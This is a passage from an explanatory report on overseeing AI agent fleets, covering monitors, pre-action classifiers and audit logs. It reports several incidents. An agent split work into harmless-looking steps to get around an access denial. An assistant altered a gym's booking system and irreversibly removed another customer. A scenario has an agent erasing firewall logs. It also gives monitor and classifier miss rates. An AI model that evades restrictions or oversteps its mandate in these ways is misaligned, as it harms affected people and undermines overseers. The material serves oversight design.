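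Testing agents before release is also a kind of sampling, because it covers only tasks the developers thought of. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and the existing pre-release tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. The model's persistence had helped it solve hard problems but had also given it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

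Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves, have long combined several of these methods. In the United States, their self-regulatory body, FINRA, requires them to supervise their staff's business messages but lets them match the amount of review to the risk. Firms commonly use software to search messages for suspicious wording, such as promises of guaranteed returns. Supervisors then read the messages it flags and a random sample of the rest. Firms must also record who reviewed what and when, and FINRA does not count just opening a message as reviewing it. A company that counts opened agent sessions as reviewed would benefit from the same rule.

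A well-known weakness of the practice is that staff can move a conversation to a private messaging app. Since 2021, US regulators have fined dozens of financial firms for failing to keep such messages. A firm can sample only what its systems record, however carefully it designs the sample. Similarly, if a branch runs an invoice agent in its own setup, outside the central logs, the sample will miss that agent's work.

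### Single actions and whole sessions

What a reviewer can learn also depends on whether they sample single actions or whole sessions. Anthropic had to use both in its study of how much autonomy people give agents. For agents that customers had built on its programming interface, the researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending an email. They could see the instructions and conversation that came with each call, but could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into a session. They could follow work in Claude Code from start to finish because it is Anthropic's own product.

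The tool calls came from thousands of deployments. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

The researchers could learn much less from single calls about what the agents were doing. They could not tell whether the financial trades some agents ordered took place, and they believed many apparent attempts to steal data were security tests. A person might also have checked the result later, in a system Anthropic could not see. Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified a human where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower than 73%. Only the linked sessions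 from Claude Code could show how long an agent worked before stopping, or what made people interrupt it.

Sampling single actions also gives more weight to agents that take many steps, as Anthropic acknowledges. If an ordinary invoice takes 8 tool calls and a disputed one takes 40, each disputed invoice is five times as likely to appear in the sample. That may be useful if disputed invoices are riskier, but a reviewer unaware of the weighting would think disputes were far more common than they are.

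Some failures don't appear in any single action. Suppose a manager has to approve every payment above $10,000, and an agent pays a $12,000 invoice in two halves, each within the limit. Someone who reads the whole session will see both payments. But if the agent made them in separate sessions, a random 1% sample of sessions has only about one chance in 10,000 of including both.

A bookkeeper who remembers paying a supplier on Tuesday may well stop a second payment to it on Thursday. This kind of memory across sessions is part of being familiar with an agent, and a reviewer who reads scattered sessions never acquires it. A simple program that compares all payments to each supplier would catch a payment split in two more reliably than either person, but somebody has to think to write it.

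### Monitors that read everything

An automated monitor, usually another AI model, can read every session and flag some for people to review, so it may catch both shared and local faults. Its main drawback is that even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms when failures are rare.

Suppose 100 of the week's 100,000 invoice sessions are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

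1. It flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and misses 10.
2. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good sessions, which is 999.
3. Reviewers receive 1,089 flags, of which 90 are real. That is about one in twelve.

Reviewing flagged sessions is still far better than random sampling. One person can read 1,089 flagged sessions in about 36 hours, nearly a full working week, and find 90 failures. The same person reading 1,089 random sessions would find about one.

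However, a reviewer who dismisses eleven of every twelve flags is likely to develop approval fatigue. If they recognise only half of the real failures they are shown, the company catches 45 a week instead of 90. The problem gets worse as the agents improve. With only 10 bad sessions a week and the same monitor, about one flag in 112 would be real, so the reviewer would have even less reason to take each one seriously.

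Grouping the flags by agent makes a faulty agent easier to spot. An agent that works normally gets about one false alarm a week across its 100 sessions. The agent with the bad note in its memory would get about 19 flags, because the monitor would catch 18 of its 20 bad sessions and probably flag one good one. A reviewer could see that 19 is unusual without knowing the agent. The counts give the company a crude baseline for every agent, which random sampling cannot do without an unreasonable amount of reviewing.

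But the 90% is an average over different kinds of failure. A monitor might catch every duplicate payment but always miss delivery costs recorded in the wrong account. The 10 failures it misses each week may then all be the same mistake, and running the same monitor on more sessions won't reveal it.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has described how, as of March 2026, it monitored the coding agents its employees used (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed coding sessions after they ended. It had access to the whole conversation, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigned any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity and alerted staff to investigate.

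In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate each one properly. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

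If the monitor recognised every case of scheming, finding none in 10 million sessions would put the rate below three in 10 million. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. Its most encouraging evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports. By the rule of three, catching all of 30 reported cases would put the miss rate below about 10%, while catching all of three would prove almost nothing. The reported cases are also the ones that people noticed. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said that test was easier than real use in several respects.

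An incident in Tarre's report shows why the monitor needed to read whole sessions. After getting an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried to get around the restriction, partly by dividing the work into steps that each looked harmless. It eventually switched to a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the attempted workaround and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. A correction like this reaches every agent that receives the instructions, whereas a bookkeeper who rewrites an instruction for a single agent improves only that agent.

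The monitor covered all but 0.1% of the traffic from internal coding agents. Out of tens of millions of sessions, that 0.1% could still be 10,000 or more. The unmonitored sessions came mainly from bespoke or local setups, where unusual faults seem most likely. The figure also covered only internal coding agents. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs of its most advanced models, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A company that says it monitors 99.9% of its agents' work should therefore say which work it counted.

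OpenAI has since expanded the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, detectors that inspect a model's internal activity while it runs. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to the August account, detectors that need little compute check every token and pass possible problems to more thorough ones that need more. This reduces the false alarms that reach people without running the most demanding checks on everything. Even so, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

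OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the activity to continue, whereas in most organisations somebody who wants to stop a process has to show that it is going wrong.

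A pause could still come up to an hour after detection. That is much faster than a weekly sample and soon enough to interrupt a fault that builds up over a day, but it would have been far too slow to save the PocketOS database.

OpenAI announced "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the chain of thought, for internal use of its model GPT-6 Astra. But reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety document for Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Changing the model can therefore make a monitor less effective, just as it can weaken an operator's knowledge of an agent. In a fleet, it does so for every agent at once.

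An AI model that checks another may also miss errors because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. If an agent misinterprets an ambiguous invoice, a monitor built on a related model may misinterpret it the same way and fail to flag the error. A human reviewer is slower and gets tired, but is less likely to make the same mistake.

### Checking actions before they happen

A monitor that reads finished sessions cannot stop a payment. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic introduced in place of Claude Code's permission prompts, examines actions before they take effect. Anthropic explains the process as follows:

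1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. It first gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.
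4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. When the developers put explanations and results back in, the classifier did worse on their tests. OpenAI instead let its monitor read everything. Both approaches have drawbacks. For example, if an agent deletes a job that the user never named, Anthropic's classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

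Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary commands from its employees, on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and on invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Type of error | First answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real commands) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an action beyond the user's instructions (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
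| Allowed an attempt to leak data (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the miss rate could be higher for dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

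In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The user knows what they meant, and a company that replaces its operators with a classifier loses that knowledge. Anthropic found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed the problem without making the classifier worse overall.

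The results have since improved. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Willison pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, but he agreed that it was better than constantly asking people for approval.

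Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical of ordinary use.

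False alarms matter less here than in a queue of flags for human review, because the agent usually finds another way after a block, which takes a little computing time but no human attention. If all 40 or so actions in a typical Claude Code session went through a check that wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, about 15% of sessions would include at least one false alarm. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions have included a block, right or wrong. Sending each block to a person would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

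An invoice company would have to decide how many missed failures it would accept in return for fewer false alarms. Suppose, as an illustration, that a monitor of whole invoice sessions had the error rates Anthropic measured on real commands. With the first answer alone, it would flag about 8,600 sessions a week, which would take 286 hours to read. One in 92 of those would be a real failure, and the monitor would miss about 7 of the 100 failures. With the full process, it would flag about 480 sessions, which would take 16 hours to read. One in six would be a real failure, and the monitor would miss 17. Most companies would probably choose the full process, and would have to find the 10 extra failures it missed some other way.

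Random sampling is a poor way to find the failures that a monitor misses. Even the monitor that misses only 10 a week leaves them among nearly 99,000 sessions without a flag, and a company would have to read about 10,000 of these to have a 63% chance of finding one. Inserting known failures, as Apollo did, and counting how many the monitor misses takes much less work. But such a test covers only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. It would include paying the small local supplier on the due date only if someone who knew that branch had helped to write it.

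## What audit logs record and who can read them

Reviewers and monitors work from records of what agents did, so they can miss a failure because nobody recorded the relevant detail. A good audit log reliably records what an agent did. It is weaker evidence of why the agent did it, and it seldom shows whether the result was what the person wanted.

### What a useful log contains

Developers mostly use logs to find out why a program failed. An overseer of agents also needs to know whose authority an agent was using and what people had told it. For one payment by the invoice agent, a useful log would contain the following:

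| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Invoice agent 412, software version 3.2, and the model it runs on | Whether a fault began with an update |
| Person it acts for | The bookkeeper at branch 12 | Who gave the task, and whether they had the authority to |
| Instructions in force | The standing instructions as they stood on 3 May | Whether the agent broke a rule that existed that day |
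| Tool calls | The payment command, with amount and account number, and the bank's reply | What the agent tried to do and what came of it |
| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what the screen showed them | Whether anybody saw the details that mattered |
| Changes to memory | A new note of the supplier's bank details, copied from an email | Where the agent's later behaviour came from |

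Instructions and memory are easy to lose because they change. If somebody rewrites the standing instructions in June and the log keeps only the latest version, a reviewer in July will judge payments made in May against the June instructions.

The agent's identity matters more in a fleet than it does for one bookkeeper. If 1,000 agents share one access token, the bank's records show only that some agent at the company made a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys. It also recommends that organisations keep a register of their agents and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it.

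But a log that shows which agent acted may not show who was behind the request. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the company is slow to notice. To detect this, a reviewer would also need a record of where each request came from.

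How long an agent's identity should last is also unsettled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether it should be fixed or last only for one task, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for the US standards agency NIST. A temporary identity is less useful to a thief. But if an agent has a new name in every session, nobody can work out its normal behaviour from the logs unless they also record a permanent label for it.

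### Linking the records of several agents

Suppose one agent reads each invoice, another compares it with the order, and a third pays it. If the first agent records $840 as $8,400 and the second misses the error, the third agent's log will show that it correctly paid the amount it was given. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which fragmented logs make it hard to find out which agent caused a wrong payment. It recommends a unified log of everything that passes between agents.

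The usual way to link such records is to give the whole job one identifier, which every agent copies into its entries. Each entry also names the step that started it. A reviewer can then start from the wrong payment and trace it back to the step where the amount changed. The link breaks if an agent hands over the work without the identifier, for instance in an ordinary email. Tools can also act outside the part of the system that the company monitors, so the log may show that the agent asked for a payment but not what the payment software did.

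### Making changes detectable

A log is poor evidence if the agent, or anyone with something to hide, can edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A dishonest employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The directorate advises companies to deny agents write access to logs and to require a person to approve any request to delete one.

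Reviewers can use a hash chain to detect changes to an audit log that other safeguards failed to prevent. The chain relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint.

1. The software calculates a fingerprint of the first entry and stores it.
2. For each later entry, it combines the new entry with the previous fingerprint and calculates a fingerprint of both together. Every fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it.
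3. At regular intervals, say every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to a separate system that the log's administrators cannot alter.
4. An auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning and compares the result with the separate copy.

A simplified example shows why this works. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of (7 × the previous fingerprint + the amount paid), starting from zero. Suppose someone later changes the second payment from $1,250 to $1,150 and recalculates the fingerprints from that point on.

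| Payment | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Altered amount | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | 480 | $480 | 480 |
| 2 | $1,250 | 610 | $1,150 | 510 |
| 3 | $95 | 365 | $95 | 665 |

The altered log ends in 665, but the separate copy has 365, so the auditor knows that somebody changed an entry. In this toy version, it is easy to change an entry without being detected, because changing $1,250 to $2,250 would leave the fingerprint at 610. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints, and cryptographers design them so that, in practice, nobody can find a change that leaves the fingerprint the same.

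The chain protects entries only after the separate system receives a fingerprint that covers them, so in this example somebody could still rewrite the last hour of entries. It also doesn't check whether entries are accurate, so if the agent misreads an invoice and logs the wrong amount, the error stays in the log.

### Conventions and official guidance

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its conventions for AI give standard names to many of the fields in a useful log, including the instructions given to a model and each tool call with its arguments. But the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the new repository had no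 official release as of 21 August. A company that buys agents from two suppliers may therefore have to translate between their logs before searching both.

The conventions also suit developers better than auditors. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary from a software vendor, points out that the fields for an agent's identity, name and version show which software ran, which is what a developer tracing a bug needs. The conventions don't cover what an auditor wants to know, which is who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether the limits held.

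Governments have asked for more than the conventions provide but have not settled how to supply it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants companies to log the tools agents used, the information they retrieved, and changes to their identities and permissions. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes a separate standard for Australian government agencies, which calls for auditable records of decisions and central "control towers" to oversee agents.

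Booth and colleagues at NIST asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. Comments closed on 2 April 2026. A hash chain addresses tampering, but recording intent is much harder because an agent's own account of its intent may be wrong.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems that compare people with a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

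The Act also requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change either period.

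Some failures take longer than six months to discover. If an audit in January uncovers a fraudulent payment made in May, a company that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum will have deleted the evidence. The duties also cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and a company that rents agents may control very few. Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations to make access to logs, retention periods and the right to an independent assessment conditions of adopting an agent.

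As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that pays invoices for a timber merchant probably meets neither condition.

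For systems that do qualify, lawyers and engineers still have to decide which events to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors won't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check something. The paper proposes logging each transfer of authority, each point where a person was meant to check the work, each attempt to correct a mistake, and who made the final decision. This is one reading of the law, and no court or regulator has had a chance to confirm it.

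### Whether anybody reads the logs

Many organisations that build agents keep some record of what the agents do. In LangChain's late-2025 survey, *State of Agent Engineering*, about 89% of respondents had some way of observing their agents' work, and about 62% had detailed records of individual steps and tool calls. LangChain makes software for building agents and sells tools for observing them, so its respondents may be keener on such tools than most. The figures don't show how often anybody reads the records.

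Other evidence comes from what developers say publicly about their systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents, and noted which safeguards each one clearly described.

| Feature | Sources that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent's tools work | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
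| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| An independent check of its work | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair its actions | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge its actions | 1 |

The pattern suggests that developers have given more thought to recording agents' actions than to how the records would be used. But 46 of the sources were research papers, whose authors have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources with detailed technical information, and they stress that companies may have unpublished controls. A company could easily measure its own reviewing by logging who opens each record and what they conclude.

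People probably read only a small part of most logs. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If every invoice session left a log that long, the company would need about 1,200 people to read them all, and the two-minute look assumed earlier would cover only a summary.

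Readers need different things from a log, so shortening it doesn't always help. As Shi and DiFranzo explain, a developer needs every step and error, while an auditor needs the permissions and policies that applied. A supplier who didn't receive a payment needs to know only what happened to it, who is responsible, and how to get the problem corrected. A full log may also contain private information that the supplier has no right to see. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for each kind of reader, all linked to the same underlying record. They also point out that a log is only evidence, and someone still needs the power to question the company and make it put things right.

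### What happened, why, and whether anyone wanted it

Audit logs are most reliable for establishing what happened, since software can record a payment or a file deletion as it occurs. If PocketOS had kept a complete log, for example, its staff could have seen which command deleted the database and which token the agent used.

It is much harder to learn from a log why an agent acted. A log can store the reasoning that many agents write out, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A coherent explanation may not help people review the work. An agent that pays a fraudster might write that it "verified the supplier's details" when it had only compared the invoice with a fraudulent email.

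A better way to investigate is to change one part of the agent's input and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a note in memory caused a wrong payment. They could run the session 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, in a test system that moves no money. If the agent makes the payment 18 times with the note and once without it, the note is very likely the cause. A single run of each kind would prove little, because an agent can act differently even when the prompts appear identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. The test works only if the log contains all of the agent's input and the developer hasn't withdrawn the model.

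An audit log may not show whether the person wanted the result. In August 2026, ABC News reported on an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. A log could have recorded every step and ended with a successful booking. The user had never approved this method but had probably never thought to forbid it either, so a reviewer would have found no broken instruction.

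### Reading traces in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows what people need to know to get an answer from an agent's records.

When the agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group, the laboratory's team could see its calculation in the records. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." Reviewers had to know the laboratory's rule for averaging, and the reason for it, to recognise the mistake. Treating one fly as typical discards the variation between flies, which the experiment needs. Someone who didn't know this could have read the same records and seen an efficient calculation that gave the right answer.

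Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Tracking software gives the position of each leg in every frame of a video. The agent has to turn the positions into speeds, smooth them, and count a leg as moving when its speed passes a threshold. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also has to match them with another file that records when the fly walks.

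Ryo's quick check is to plot the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But one error he described can pass this check. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to know that the two languages count differently and check for a shift of one frame.

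The team also had to know what was in the agent's instructions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a very detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent only to assemble steps the scientists had already worked out. Without the prompts, a reviewer comparing two logs with the same correct result could not tell which agent had chosen a sound method and which had been given one, and so would not know which to trust with a new task.

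These reviewers mostly needed expertise in fruit flies, statistics and programming. Knowing the agent might have helped them decide where to look first, but an equally expert stranger could have found the same mistakes from the same records. For failures like these, a full log and a reader who understands the work can therefore largely make up for the lack of familiarity. The laboratory is a favourable case, though, because its scientists had set the tasks themselves and had reference answers to compare, which a company does not have for each of its invoices.

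### A payment to a new bank account

For an ordinary invoice, the missing knowledge may be about one supplier and one bookkeeper. Suppose the invoice agent's log contains this line:

> 14 May, 10:42. Agent 412 paid $8,400 to Harlow Timber, account ending 3391. Invoice matches order. Amount within limit. Payment completed.

A stranger sees a routine payment because Harlow Timber has supplied the firm for six years, the order exists, and the amount is within the agent's limit. The stranger does not recognise the last four digits of the account.

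The bookkeeper notices the account at once, because Harlow Timber's has always ended in 0175. They also know that its owner phones about anything to do with money and hasn't phoned about this. They would ring the owner and, if the account turned out not to be Harlow Timber's, ask the bank to recall the payment. If the owner had phoned last week to say that the company was changing banks, the bookkeeper would read the same log line and move on, because whether it is alarming depends on what they know.

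Extra fields could give a stranger much of this knowledge:

| What the bookkeeper knows | Field that would help a stranger | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The account is new | The previous account and the date of the last payment to it | Very little, since software can fill this in |
| Where the new details came from | The message that contained them, with the sender's full address | A thief may be writing from the supplier's real mailbox |
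| Whether anybody confirmed them | Who phoned, when, and where they found the number | Somebody may fill in the field without phoning, or ring a number from the thief's email |
| What they told the agent | The author and source of every note in its memory | Colleagues may share an account, so the name may be wrong |
| The owner always phones about money | A note on the supplier's habits | Nobody may think to write one |

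Recording where memory notes come from would be especially useful. If the log shows that the agent copied a note from an incoming email, a stranger can be as suspicious of the note as the bookkeeper would be.

The record of a phone call takes the most work, because a person has to make the call and write it down. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the fleet's weekly sessions involved new suppliers or changed bank details. At one minute each, writing the notes alone would take 83 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs, and the calls would take longer. This work would be more worthwhile if the company's software held each payment until somebody had completed the field, because the stranger would then not have to spot the problem in a log after the money had gone.

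Even with all these fields, the stranger wouldn't know the owner's habits as the bookkeeper does. That may not matter for this fraud, since a call to the supplier's old number would expose it. It would matter more for the small local supplier that the bookkeeper likes to pay early, because the stranger couldn't tell from any bank record or email that a payment on the due date was a mistake.

### Where logs do better than an operator

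An operator's memory can also be wrong. After the payment to the new account, the bookkeeper may be certain they told the agent to ask before making such a payment. The log might show that the instruction was "never pay a new supplier without asking me." Harlow Timber was not a new supplier, so the agent followed the instruction as written. After reading the log, the bookkeeper can add new bank accounts to the rule, when they might otherwise have blamed the agent and left the instruction unchanged.

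Logs also remain when people leave. A new bookkeeper who wonders why the agent holds back one supplier's invoices can look up when the rule first appeared and who wrote it and, if that person is still at the company, ask them about it. The records can outlast the agent as well, if somebody looks after them. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* tells government agencies to make sure logs are secure when they shut an agent down.

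Searching a whole fleet's logs can also expose a fraud that no single operator could see. An investigator at the large company who searched for other payments to the account ending in 3391 might find that agents at three branches had paid it in the same week, each for a different long-standing supplier. Three unrelated companies are very unlikely to share a bank account, so this would be strong evidence of fraud even to an investigator who had never heard of them. Even if the bookkeepers at those branches knew their agents well, each would have seen only one supplier that seemed to have changed banks.

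## Who sets the task, who watches and who answers for the result

An investigator who finds that three branches have paid the same unknown account still needs someone with the power to stop the agents, and someone who can explain what the agents were supposed to do. At the small firm, the bookkeeper is all of these people. They set the task, want the result, watch the work, can stop it, and take the angry phone call if a supplier goes unpaid. A large company usually divides these roles. One plausible arrangement for the invoice agents looks like this:

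| Role | Who holds it at the large company | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Head office, which writes the standing instructions | Knowledge of each branch's suppliers |
| Benefiting from the result | The branch that owes the money | A view of how the agent did the work |
| Watching the work | A central review team | Knowledge of what the branch wanted |
| Stopping an agent | The IT department | Any way to judge whether a payment is wrong |
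| Answering for mistakes | The finance director | Time to look at the work |

### What each separation costs

A reviewer who did not set the task has to guess what the person who set it wanted. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Some of her reasons concern a single action, such as sending a particular draft, while others are broader, such as keeping unpublished work confidential or protecting the group's standing. An agent can satisfy the narrow reasons and still fail the broad ones. Suppose it politely turned down a journalist. A reviewer would see a well-written reply, and only the head of the group would know that she wanted the publicity.

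People who delegate to other people pass on their broader reasons through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues point out that there is no reliable equivalent with agents. The company's reviewers could at least ask the branch what it wanted, but at five minutes a call, phoning about each of the 1,089 sessions that the monitor flagged in the earlier example would take 91 hours a week.

People at the branch know what they wanted but see only the outcome. The user whose assistant altered a gym's booking system got the classes they had asked for, so had little reason to look further. Someone who benefits from a shortcut is also less likely to complain about it.

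An agent takes longer to stop when the person watching it cannot stop it themselves. If an agent handles 20 invoices a day and the IT department takes two days to act on a warning, the agent will process another 40. The department has some reason to hesitate, because stopping the agent delays payments and the department cannot tell whether the warning is right.

The finance director is in the most awkward position. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. The company has made the finance director answerable for a wrong payment without putting anybody in a position to prevent one.

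### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest an automated system can protect the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

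In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver glancing down before the crash, and the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been disabled. The driver may well have been inattentive, but she had no say in how the software worked or whether automatic braking was on.

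Suppose the company puts one employee in charge of 300 invoice agents, which run 30,000 sessions a week. An employee who did nothing else for 40 hours could review 1,200 sessions at two minutes each. If an agent pays a fraudster in one session, there is a 96% chance that the employee never saw it. The register names only the employee, although head office wrote the instructions, a supplier chose the model and the IT department set the permissions.

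Other people may be quick to hold that employee responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 participants judged how responsible one human member of a two-member bank lending team was for a mistake by the team. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system instead of a person, even when they imagined themselves as that human. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI has less freedom to act otherwise. The cases were imagined and involved one person and one AI system, so it is unclear whether people would judge someone with 300 agents as harshly.

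Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, which investigators traced to a software error. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when the manufacturer was already considered at fault. Many wrong payments also come to light slowly, which gives a company time to find out who wrote a bad instruction, though it may prefer not to know. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" often shifts liability from the companies that provide AI systems to users and contractors.

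### Failures that fall between overseers

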